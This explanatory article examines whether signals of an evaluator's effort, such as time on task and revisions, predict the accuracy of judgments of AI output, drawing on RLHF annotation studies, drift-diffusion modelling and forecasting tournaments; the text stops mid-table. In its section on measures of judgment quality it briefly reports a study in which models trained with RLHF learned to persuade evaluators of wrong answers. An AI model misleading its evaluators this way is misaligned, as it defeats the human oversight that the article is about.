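# Does an evaluator's effort predict the quality of their judgment? Evidence for human oversight of AI

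## What do effort and judgment quality mean when people evaluate AI?

People judge the output of AI systems when they label training data, choose between model-written answers, and check a model's work before someone uses it. The projects that collect these judgments often cannot tell which are right. For example, an annotator might read a short conversation between a user and an AI model, compare two candidate replies, and pick the less harmful one, all in 48 seconds. There is no answer key, so the project must decide whether to trust the label based on the choice, the timing, and perhaps a log of scrolls and clicks.

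Forty-eight seconds is a normal time for this kind of judgment. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 professional annotators across 4,200 such judgments. The median time was 48.0 seconds when annotators compared replies for harmlessness and 47.0 seconds when they compared them for helpfulness; the means were 56.2 and 57.4 seconds. The timing gives no reason to suspect this annotator of carelessness, but it isn't evidence that the choice was good either. Researchers have studied whether time and other signs of effort predict accuracy among forecasters, crowd workers and peer reviewers, as well as in AI work. Here, "evaluator" means the person making the judgment in any of these settings, including someone who checks AI output.

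### Where human judgments enter AI work

The simplest use is labelling, in which a person marks an image or a sentence and a model learns to reproduce the mark. Preference labels record which of two AI answers a person judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train a model towards answers that people prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers use RLHF because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula for a model to optimise, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one.

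In outline, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and an evaluator picks one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, so that it predicts which answers people would prefer. They then have the reward model score fresh answers from the language model, and adjust the language model towards high scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give the usual formula for the prediction, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have reward scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

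exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Unless the developers weight the labels, a careless choice counts as much as a careful one. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that noise affects more than 20 per cent of the labels in many preference datasets.

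Accuracy is hard to observe here. Two people may legitimately prefer different answers, so a project cannot call a preference label mistaken just because someone else would have chosen differently. Developers could look instead at how well the trained model performs, but Liu and colleagues point out that this result arrives late and mixes the labels of many annotators, often with AI-generated data as well. Developers can learn little from it about any one annotator. A sound label also doesn't show that the chosen answer is correct, because, as Lambert notes, both answers may be wrong and the evaluator may have picked the better of the two.

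Outcomes can also be a poor measure of quality in professional work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *JudgmentBench* that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad, and a weak one can win because the law favours its side. And a project that already had the right answer would not need people to check AI output before use.

### Effort, and the signals of effort

Effort here means the attention and mental work that a person puts into a judgment, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (Hack, Halperin and Wolff, 2026) describes three kinds of account. Some researchers treat effort as a force exerted against resistance, such as the impulse to answer at once. Others treat it as the use of limited resources. A third group treats it as what connects a person's capacity and the demands of the task to the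 resulting performance. Hack and colleagues suggest that effort is best understood as a latent construct, which researchers must infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly, and report that it has no universal marker.

The third account suits evaluation best because it separates effort from ability. A novice can work hard on a medical question and get it wrong, while a specialist answers it correctly with little effort.

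A project can observe only effort signals, meaning things it takes as signs of effort. All the common signals miss some part of that effort.

| Effort signal | What the project records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Time between seeing an item and submitting a judgment | Breaks and distractions; the speed that comes with expertise |
| Active time | Time on task with idle pauses removed | Thought during a long pause; clicking without attention counts as work |
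| Rereading | Returns to a passage after leaving it | Whether the evaluator was checking a choice or could not make one |
| Revisions | Changes to a judgment | Whether the changes improved it; second thoughts that confirmed the first choice |
| Rationale length | Words in a written explanation | Whether the reasons are sound, and whether they came before the choice |
| Self-report | The evaluator's own rating of effort | Work that did not feel hard; carelessness that nobody admits |

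Raw time on task can be implausibly long. When Yang and colleagues recruited lawyers to assess AI-written legal work, 56 timing records exceeded 30 minutes, and the longest, for a single evaluation, was 3,244 minutes (54 hours). To correct for idle time, He and colleagues removed pauses longer than 30 seconds, which is sensible but also removes long pauses in which an annotator was thinking. Time also depends on the format of the task. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two documents and 4.73 minutes to score one document against a rubric (a checklist of criteria), yet the comparisons identified the better work more reliably.

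A low figure is just as hard to interpret. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. To read both stories in full in 108 seconds, a person would have to read more than 550 words a minute, even if they spent no time on the ratings. The researchers considered whether one very fast annotator had been inattentive but kept the data, partly because the pace stayed steady over the 60 pairs. A steady pace is evidence that the annotator's attention didn't collapse late in the task, but a person who skimmed throughout would probably keep a steady pace too.

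In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference items and had 300 participants uncover it with the mouse, to log what each person read. Rereading was more common among participants who agreed with one another, while switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word). A single count of how often people went back over the text would therefore combine a behaviour associated with agreement and one associated with disagreement. The share of words read did not differ between the groups, and de Langis and colleagues note that people can read less of the text because they are careless or because the decision is easy.

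Explanations take far longer to collect. When He and colleagues had annotators watch a replay of their own session and explain each choice aloud, the explanation added an average of 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item, about five times as long as the judgment itself. The explanations helped a language model predict the same annotator's choices on other items, whereas raw interface logs made the predictions worse than they were with past labels alone. But predicting a choice doesn't show whether it is right, and the researchers caution that an explanation given afterwards may partly rationalise the decision.

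Even an honest self-report can misstate how much effort a person invested. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* distinguishes invested effort from perceived effort. The two often rise and fall together when the workload varies, but they diverge in mental fatigue. A tired evaluator may find the work exhausting while putting less effort into it.

### Measures of judgment quality

Judgment quality is how often, or how closely, an evaluator's judgments match the right answers. The most direct way to measure it is to mix in gold items, whose right answers are already known. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) had 160 people label handwritten digits and kept labels only from those who identified three unambiguous digits correctly. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that judge answers about long videos, made 10 per cent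 of its items trivial questions and discarded the ratings of any worker who failed one. Gold items this easy identify people who are not paying attention, but they give little information about who is good at the hard items.

Yang and colleagues built harder comparisons by prompting a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality. In direct comparisons, lawyers preferred the higher-level document 66.9 per cent of the time. The better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker ones to reverse the difference in length and asked for new judgments. They estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. The lawyers may have been biased towards longer documents, or thorough legal work may take more words. Either way, an answer key that researchers construct is only as reliable as the method they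 used to construct it.

Some evaluators give a probability instead of a choice. The Brier score is the mean squared error of these probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a reviewer gives three AI-written programs a 90, 70 and 60 per cent chance of working, and only the third fails. The errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, their squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the mean is 0.153. A perfect reviewer scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score requires a known outcome, so it best suits forecasting, where the outcome eventually becomes known.

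When there are no known answers, projects measure agreement between evaluators instead. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. de Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25 for their preference labels. *PlaylistEval* reports an alpha of 0.781 and, separately, that 93.0 per cent of ratings matched the intended answer. It is right to report the two separately, because agreement shows only that evaluators respond to the same thing. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators may all rely on surface cues, and Lambert lists some known ones, including an answer's length and how it begins. Evaluators who always choose the longer answer will agree perfectly but will all be wrong whenever the shorter one is right.

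Low agreement can also mislead. Liu and colleagues model a careless label as a coin flip and a careful one as a draw from the spread of opinion in the population. If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A, and an expert inspector also has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it, a perfectly careful annotator will agree with the expert 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), against 50 per cent for a coin flipper. On three of their four real datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator to tell careful annotators from careless ones with tolerable error. They propose showing annotators some items twice and checking whether the two labels match. Differences of taste between annotators don't affect this check, but an annotator with a consistent bias will pass it.

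The remaining stand-in for judgment quality is a third party's rating of the judgment and its rationale. The rater often has no better access to the truth than the evaluator did, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can earn a high rating. Experiments with AI models show how far approval and correctness can diverge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

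### Three comparisons, and what a correlation shows

Data on effort and quality usually form a grid of people and items. In *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, De Boeck and Jeon (2019) describe a grid with a response time and an accuracy for each person on each item. Researchers can make three comparisons with such a grid, and the results are not interchangeable.

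Comparing people shows whether evaluators who take longer on average are more often right, but the result mixes effort with skill. Comparing items shows whether people are more often right on the items that take longer, but hard items take more time and produce more errors, even if every extra second helps. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, describes how this happens. Only the last comparison, which holds the person and the item fixed and varies the effort, shows whether trying harder would have improved the judgment. It is also the hardest to make, because nobody can judge the same item for the first time twice, so researchers approximate it by randomly assigning deadlines, instructions or payments.

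An invented example shows how the comparisons can give opposite results. A specialist is right on 85 per cent of items when spending 30 seconds on each and on 90 per cent when spending 60. A novice is right on 60 per cent at 90 seconds and 65 per cent at 120. Both gain five points from an extra half-minute, but when the four results are pooled, the slower judgments look much less accurate.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give speed and accuracy as a standard example. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but the same person becomes less accurate by hurrying. Counts of revised answers can mislead in a similar way. In one set of test results that Kievit and colleagues discuss, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by 8.5 to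 1, but that count pools test takers of different ability and does not give the odds for any one of them. Pooling can also make a link disappear. *The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance* describes earlier work in which speed and ability were almost uncorrelated across students, but departures from a student's expected time on an item were still related to accuracy.

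The way effort predicts accuracy can therefore differ from the way it affects accuracy. In the invented example, discarding the slow judgments would raise a project's average accuracy because it would remove the novice's work, but telling everyone to hurry on the basis of the same data would lower it. Filtering labels requires only that a signal predicts quality, for whatever reason, while asking or paying evaluators to slow down requires that effort improves quality. Kievit and colleagues argue that the most informative way to test for a causal effect is to intervene, preferably within the same individuals.

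Most studies summarise the link between effort and judgment quality as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so an r of 0.3 between time and accuracy accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy. If both quantities follow a bell curve, an evaluator in the slower half of the group would then have about a 60 per cent chance of being in the more accurate half, compared with 50 per cent if time and accuracy were unrelated. That difference may be useful across thousands of labels, but it is a poor basis for judging one person.

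For comparison, He and colleagues found that annotators who often chose "neutral" on one task also did so on the other, with an r of 0.728, which accounts for 53 per cent of the variance. Only ten people did both tasks, so the true r could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Pooling the judgments of the invented specialist and novice gives an r of −0.79 between time and accuracy, although more time makes both of them more accurate. r also measures only straight-line relations, so it can be near zero when very fast and very slow judgments are both poor, even though timing would then be quite informative about accuracy.

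## Why can slower answers be less accurate?

People make more mistakes when they have to hurry. Experiments with deadlines have confirmed this speed–accuracy trade-off many times. But when people choose their own pace, their slower answers are often less accurate. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, note that in many choice experiments slower decisions are less likely to match the option a person usually picks. Both patterns can hold for the same people, because hard items take more time and produce more errors. The drift-diffusion model expresses this explanation mathematically.

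### How the model works

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether an AI model's answer to a factual question is right. The drift-diffusion model treats the decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, meaning the evaluator leans neither way, and each moment of thought adds to or subtracts from it. Evidence for the correct judgment counts as positive and evidence for the incorrect one as negative, although the evaluator doesn't know which is which. The evaluator gives the correct judgment if the total reaches +a before −a, and the incorrect one if it reaches −a first.

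Drift, written v, is the average amount by which the total rises per unit of time. It is high when the item is easy or the evaluator is skilled. Caution, written a, is the amount of evidence that the evaluator requires before answering. Random noise pushes the total above and below its average path, so even a skilled evaluator sometimes reaches the wrong threshold. When the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, two formulas follow, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) sets out:

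P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with 2av in place of the difference between two reward scores. In the time formula, tanh(av) is the share of correct judgments minus the share of incorrect ones. The total ends at +a after a correct judgment and at −a after an incorrect one, so on average it ends at a × tanh(av). It moves at an average speed of v, so the mean time is that distance divided by v. With a caution of 1 and a drift of 1, for example, 88 per cent of judgments are correct and 12 per cent are incorrect, so the mean time is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

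These times are in arbitrary units and cover only the decision. Recorded time on task also includes non-decision time, such as time spent taking in the question and clicking a button.

### Differences in caution and differences in difficulty

The formulas give the following results for two evaluators, one hasty and one cautious, who each judge an easy item and a hard item.

| | Easy item (v = 1) | Hard item (v = 0.5) |
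|---|---|---|
| Hasty evaluator (a = 1) | 88% correct in 0.76 time units | 73% correct in 0.92 |
| Cautious evaluator (a = 2) | 98% correct in 1.93 | 88% correct in 3.05 |

The cautious evaluator is slower and more accurate than the hasty one on both items, so time correlates positively with accuracy when evaluators differ only in caution. But each evaluator is slower and less accurate on the hard item than on the easy one, so time correlates negatively with accuracy across items that differ only in difficulty. Differences in skill also produce a negative correlation, because a specialist has a higher drift than a novice on the same item and is therefore faster and more accurate.

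Pooled judgments can show a positive correlation between time and accuracy, a negative one or none. If a project collects equal numbers of all four kinds of judgment in the table, the correlation between mean time and accuracy across the four cells is 0.42. If the cautious evaluator's threshold is 1.2 instead of 2, the correlation becomes −0.38, because the evaluators differ little in caution and difficulty accounts for most of the variation in accuracy. If the project sends every hard item to the original cautious evaluator and every easy one to the hasty evaluator, both are right 88 per cent of the time, although the cautious evaluator takes four times as long. In all three cases, either evaluator would be more accurate if they were more cautious.

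People in real groups can differ enough in caution that the slower ones are more accurate overall. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, participants took 2.27 seconds per decision on average and were right 67.4 per cent of the time. Those who took longer tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model and found that accuracy rose with both the threshold and the drift, as the formulas imply.

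### When the person and the item stay the same

In the simplest version of the model, if the same evaluator could judge the same item afresh many times, the quick judgments and the slow ones would be equally accurate. Slower answers would therefore be no better even without the differences between people and items that contribute to these reversals.

Every path of evidence that ends at +a has a mirror image that ends at −a at the same moment. The original path is exp(2av) times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio depends on where the path ends and not on how long it took, so the odds of a correct judgment are the same at every response time. In the table's first cell, judgments are correct 88 per cent of the time whether they take 0.2 time units or 2. The evaluator is quick when the evidence happens to point consistently one way and slow when it keeps cancelling out, but has the same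 net evidence at the moment of answering in both cases.

Extra time improves accuracy when a deadline, rather than the evidence, determines when the judgment ends. Suppose an experimenter interrupts the evaluator at a fixed moment and takes whichever answer the evidence favours. With a drift of 1, the evaluator is right 69 per cent of the time after 0.25 time units, 84 per cent after 1 and 98 per cent after 4. Experiments with deadlines can therefore show a strong trade-off between speed and accuracy in people whose freely timed answers show none, so a project can't estimate the benefit of more time by comparing the fast and slow judgments in its logs.

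Real data usually depart from the simplest version of the model, and errors are often slower than correct answers. The oldest explanation is that drift varies from trial to trial. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) explain in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* that trials with low drift tend to be slow and also produce a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose a cautious evaluator (a = 2) judges a set of items that look alike to the project, but the drift is 1 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest. About 87 per cent of the errors come from the low-drift items. Errors take 2.90 time units on average and correct judgments 2.46, although response time does not predict accuracy within either half.

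The evaluator's starting point can also vary, which tends to make errors faster instead of slower. An evaluator who leans towards the wrong answer before seeing any evidence starts closer to the wrong threshold, so the error tends to come early. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference*, used this contrast to explain why people and rats differed when judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Human errors tended to be slower than correct responses, while rat errors tended to be faster. In the simulations, varying only the drift always made errors slower, and varying only the starting point always made them faster. A fixed preference for one side had the same effect as random variation in the starting point, so an evaluator who habitually favours the answer on the left might make fast errors even while paying attention.

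Slower answers can also be less accurate because people require less evidence as time passes. The simplest model assumes that the evaluator knows how far apart the options are but not which is better. Fudenberg and colleagues analysed a person who doesn't know the size of the difference either. If the evidence is still near zero after long thought, the options are probably almost equal, so further thought is worth little. The best policy is therefore to lower the threshold of evidence over time. If the drift is 1 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, accuracy falls from 88 per cent for the earliest answers to 73 per cent for those given at the lower threshold.

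Researchers can't always tell these explanations apart. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth analysed a memory experiment in which 132 people each completed 20 sessions. People were 253 milliseconds faster on average when they recognised a word they had studied than when they failed to recognise one, but their right and wrong answers about new words did not clearly differ in speed. The researchers then added measured sources of variation in drift to their model, including how common each word was and recorded brain activity. If varying drift fully explained the slow errors, the model should have needed much less random variation to fit the data. It needed almost as much as before, so the researchers concluded that other mechanisms also contributed.

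### Reading and problem solving

The tasks in these experiments take a few seconds at most, whereas evaluators of AI output often have to read a page of text and reason about it. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) studied longer tasks in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, using data from 1,020 adults in Germany who took part in a trial of an international skills survey. The participants worked on computers with no overall time limit. In the reading tasks, they found information in texts, such as the latest time at which children should arrive at a preschool. In the problem-solving tasks, they used simulated websites and other software to do things such as finding job sites that required neither registration nor a fee.

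The researchers estimated how the log-odds of success changed with the logarithm of time on task, adjusting for each person's skill and each task's difficulty. The coefficient was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the time was associated with odds of success about a third lower in reading and almost 50 per cent higher in problem solving. The problem-solving tasks were also much harder. An average person had a 33 per cent chance of success on an average problem-solving task, compared with 65 per cent on an average reading task.

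Difficulty and skill mattered within each domain as well. For some contrasting cases, the fitted coefficients were:

| | Able person, easy task | Weak person, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | +0.55 |
| Problem solving | −0.62 | +1.69 |

In both domains, slower answers were less likely to be correct when an able person was doing an easy task, and more likely to be correct when a weak person was doing a hard one. Goldhammer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing automatic from controlled thinking. Skilled readers process easy text automatically, so a long delay suggests that something has gone wrong. Hard problems require deliberate steps, and people who give up early don't complete them. They also describe a 1990 study by Neubauer in which time on figural reasoning tasks was uncorrelated with test scores overall, but the correlation was negative for easy tasks and positive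 for hard ones.

How people spent their time also mattered. In the job-search task, total time did not significantly predict success among the 182 people who attempted it. But people who spent longer on the two web pages that met the criteria were more likely to succeed, and people who spent longer on the list of search results were less likely to. Time on irrelevant pages made no clear difference. A project that records only total time would not distinguish an evaluator who spends five minutes checking the decisive step of an AI-written proof from one who spends five minutes on its introduction.

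The study does not show that slowing down would have helped the problem solvers, because nobody assigned participants to work faster or slower. Goldhammer and colleagues acknowledge that motivated people may both take more time and think harder. Their result is best read as a guide to when more time on task predicts a better answer. A project would need to know roughly how hard its items are and how skilled its evaluators are before it could tell whether a long time should raise or lower its confidence in a judgment.

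### Departures from a person's usual pace

Another approach is to compare people with themselves. In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) analysed 29 data sets from cognitive tasks to find out whether people were more accurate when they took a little longer. A preprint of the same work, *Speed accuracy tradeoff?* (2020), says they used "idiosyncratic within-person variation in speed", meaning the occasions when someone was faster or slower than their own norm. Habitually slow people therefore did not count as slow when they worked at their usual pace. The researchers also tested the method in extensive simulations.

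Domingue and colleagues found no consistent relationship between response time and accuracy. Taking slightly longer went with higher accuracy in some data sets but not in many others, and the relationship seemed to depend on difficulty. Response time was generally a weak predictor of whether an answer was right. However, time limits consistently reduced accuracy, and among very fast responses, the slightly slower ones were usually more accurate. Both results fit the idea that a person needs a minimum amount of time to answer, and that extra time beyond this often indicates difficulty. People whose speed varied more from item to item were also typically less able, so an uneven pace may be informative even when the time spent on a single answer is not.

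The method doesn't remove every source of confounding. Someone may be slower than usual on an item because they are being careful or because they don't know the material. Only the extra care should improve the answer, but we can't tell the two apart from the recorded time. Results may differ between data sets because how often each reason applies probably varies from task to task.

A review by De Boeck and Jeon found a more regular pattern in statistical models of test data. After the models accounted for the person and the item, faster responses were usually more accurate. Rapid guessing can't explain this, because guesses are fast and often wrong, which would make slow answers look more accurate. One exception comes from *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, in which people took an average of 15.9 seconds to complete each visual pattern. Correct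 answers were slower than incorrect ones, people with higher scores were slower, and harder items took longer.

Professional chess allows an unusually good test, because a computer can grade every move and estimate how hard the decision was. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, examined 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between strong players. When they compared moves by the same player within the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the computer's best move. The figure was still 1.6 points after they controlled for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best and second-best moves. For the same time spent on a move, players with more time left on the clock were slightly more likely to find the best one.

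Slower chess moves may be less accurate because players think for longer when a position baffles them, even if they do better than they would have by moving at once. Controls for difficulty probably miss some of this effect, since a position can be easy for a computer and baffling for a particular player. The data therefore don't establish Sunde and colleagues' suggestion that longer thought does not help players find the best move in complex positions. Difficulty is measured exceptionally well in chess, yet controlling for it doesn't remove the negative relationship between time and accuracy. Such controls are unlikely to remove it in an annotation project that has only a rough guess at how hard each item is.

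Theory doesn't settle whether slower answers should be more or less accurate either. In *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (Majumdar and Bhaktha, 2026), evidence moves towards a level set by the gap between a person's ability and the item's difficulty, rather than drifting at a constant rate. This model predicts that a person's slower answers are more accurate than their faster ones when their ability exceeds the difficulty, and less accurate when their ability is below it. Goldhammer and colleagues observed almost the reverse, although they compared different people on the same task, or different tasks for the same person. Majumdar and Bhaktha also found that their model did not fully account for accuracy and response time in data from an international mathematics test.

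### From test questions to AI output

Judging AI output has the same features that make response times misleading in these studies. Evaluators usually set their own pace, they differ in skill and caution, and some items are much harder than others. So there is no reason to assume that a slow judgment is careful, or that discarding fast judgments would leave the best ones.

The tasks also differ in ways that limit how far the numbers apply to evaluators. An evaluator comparing two long answers spends much of the time reading, and two equally careful people may read at different speeds. The evaluator may also check several claims in turn, making a separate decision about each, whereas the basic model describes a single decision. Boag and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, warn that conclusions from such models are valid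 only if the task closely matches the model's assumptions. The formulas help explain how caution and difficulty can confound each other, but they should not be used to calculate an evaluator's accuracy from a 48-second judgment.

Incentives also differ, since a chess professional wants to win, while an annotator paid a fixed amount per item has a reason to answer as soon as possible. Very fast, careless answers may therefore be more common in annotation than in the studies above, and in that range slower answers tend to be more accurate. With preference labels, a long response time can also mean that the evaluator likes both answers about equally.

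The greatest difference is that test designers can use their answer key to work out which items are hard, and a project checking AI output often can't. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 people graded solutions to school-level maths problems, and some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. People correctly graded 83.1 per cent of the sound solutions but 74.5 per cent of these flawed ones. When the flaw was a missing step, they did little better than chance. A project would have to find the missing step before it could classify that solution as hard.

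Hard items also don't always slow people down. In the drift-diffusion model, an item that misleads the evaluator has a negative drift, because the evidence points on average towards the wrong judgment. With a drift of −1 and a caution of 1, the evaluator is right only 12 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average, the same as on the easy item in the table. Doubling the evaluator's caution makes the judgment slower and reduces accuracy to 2 per cent. A project can therefore use response time to help find items that leave evaluators undecided, but not to distinguish easy items from misleading ones.

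## Do forecasters who work harder forecast better?

Forecasting provides the cleanest evidence on whether effort predicts judgment quality, because researchers can check forecasts against what happens. When people estimate the chance that a president will still be in office at the end of January, even the researchers don't know the answer, but they can check it in February. They don't have to construct an answer key or rely on agreement between evaluators. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, since an event with a 10 per cent chance still happens one time in ten, but luck largely averages out over dozens of questions.

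Much of this evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to forecast world events most accurately. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recorded its forecasters' predictions, how often they returned to a question, how long they spent on it and, in many cases, the reasons they gave.

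### Time, revisions and accuracy

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of these forecasters over the first two years. Forecasters chose which of 199 questions to answer, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in early 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, and forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed. Anyone who met a minimum level of participation received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards gave people a reason to care about their scores, but nobody had to work hard. Effort varied a good deal, with the average number of forecasts per question ranging from 1 to more than 6.

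The tournament's Brier score added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question it ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The average forecaster scored 0.30, against 0.53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes. The researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question so that no one could gain an advantage by picking easy questions. Accuracy measured this way was fairly stable. The 100 people who did best on the first 25 questions beat the 100 who did worst by about half a standard deviation on the rest.

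Some signals of effort predicted this accuracy well. People who made more forecasts per question tended to have lower Brier scores, which are better (a correlation of −0.49). So did people with longer deliberation times, meaning they viewed a question for longer before forecasting (−0.30). The number of questions attempted had a correlation of 0.07 with Brier score, which was not statistically significant. People who attempted more questions also tended to deliberate less on each, so a project that counted only output would have tended to reward shorter deliberation.

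Behaviour also predicted accuracy better than ability did. Mellers and colleagues calculated multiple correlations, which measure how closely the best combination of several variables tracks accuracy. The correlation was 0.54 for updating and deliberation time together, and 0.31 for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. It was 0.34 for training and teamwork, and 0.64 for all seven variables. The researchers acknowledge that these figures would be smaller in new data, because they calculated them on the same forecasters they used to fit the models. The comparison also favoured behaviour because they recorded it while people were making the forecasts in question, but measured ability with tests taken beforehand.

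### Whether the extra work improved the forecasts

Forecasters who update often get better average scores partly because they can use later news. Suppose two forecasters both give a president a 70 per cent chance of staying in office until the end of January. One never updates, while the other reads a few weeks later that a rebellion has collapsed and raises the forecast to 95 per cent. If the president stays, the first forecaster scores 0.18 and the second averages 0.09, although they were equally good when they had the same information.

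Mellers and colleagues tested this by scoring only each person's first forecast on a question, and the effect of updating disappeared. When they scored only the last forecast, the effect grew. Returning to a question probably improved people's later forecasts, but frequent updaters were no better than others at judging the evidence they had at the start.

Deliberation time still predicted accuracy when only first forecasts counted, so later news can't explain the link. But the link was weaker than the raw correlation of −0.30 suggests. With the other variables controlled, the standardised coefficient was −0.13 for deliberation time and −0.45 for updating. Teamwork and updating probably account for most of the difference between −0.30 and −0.13, since both were associated with longer deliberation and better accuracy.

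The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of about 15, and team members deliberated longer and forecast more accurately. In a statistical model, deliberation time accounted for about a quarter of the teams' advantage. However, the random assignment shows only that teamwork increased both deliberation and accuracy, not that longer deliberation improved accuracy. Team members also shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning, which takes time and could itself improve a forecast.

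Longer deliberation may also be a sign of a careful person. People who spent longer on a test of visual patterns before the tournament made slightly more accurate forecasts (a correlation of 0.12). Extra time on that test could hardly have improved their forecasts, so some of the link between time and accuracy must come from differences between people.

These results are consistent with the finding that slower answers to test questions and slower chess moves are often less accurate. Mellers and colleagues averaged each person's time over many questions and adjusted the scores for difficulty, so a few hard questions could not make slow forecasters seem less accurate. Forecasters can also use the time to find new evidence, whereas a chess player can already see the whole position.

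### Frequent updates and small updates

A count of revisions combines several habits, which Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) measured separately in *Small steps to accuracy*: how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they re-entered the same number. They used all four years of the tournament, with 481 questions and 515 forecasters who worked alone. To keep luck on particular questions from creating a link between habits and accuracy, they measured each person's habits on a random half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half.

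The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. With other habits at their average, the model predicted a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.39 for someone who made 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.33 for someone who made 2.8. The gap was equally large between people whose changes averaged 31 percentage points and those whose changes averaged 10.

Forecasters who updated often differed from those who made small changes. Frequent updaters logged in more often, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness, but they did not score higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their first forecasts were no better than other people's, and their advantage appeared later, as it had in the earlier study. People who made small changes had higher fluid intelligence and more accurate first forecasts,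 but they logged in less often and did not click on more news links. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that how often people update reflects how much information they process, while the size of their changes may reflect how well they process it.

Small changes are therefore mostly a sign that the first forecast was good, because someone who starts close to the right probability doesn't need to move far. Other people wouldn't forecast better just by making smaller changes. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with changes up to 30 per cent smaller, Brier scores became as much as 4 per cent worse. Slightly larger changes would have helped most people, but only a little.

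Re-entering an unchanged forecast is extra work that a project can easily count, but forecasters who did it more often were slightly less accurate, after allowing for their other habits. Re-entry can't have lowered their accuracy, because the tournament automatically carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. They were also less accurate on their first forecasts, before they had re-entered anything. Some may have been checking in without looking for new information, although the logs don't record what they were thinking.

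The benefit of updating often also seems to have a limit. The tournament placed its top 2 per cent of performers, known as superforecasters, in elite teams, where they made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question. Among them, how often they updated no longer clearly predicted accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that each additional revision helps less as forecasters revise more often.

### Effort signals and a track record

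Effort signals may be of little use when a person's past accuracy is already known. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) compared many possible signs of skill in the same 515 forecasters. The table gives each sign's correlation with a person's error on a separate set of questions, so a positive number means that higher values went with worse forecasts.

| Sign of skill | Correlation with error on other questions |
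|---|---|
| Past error | 0.74 |
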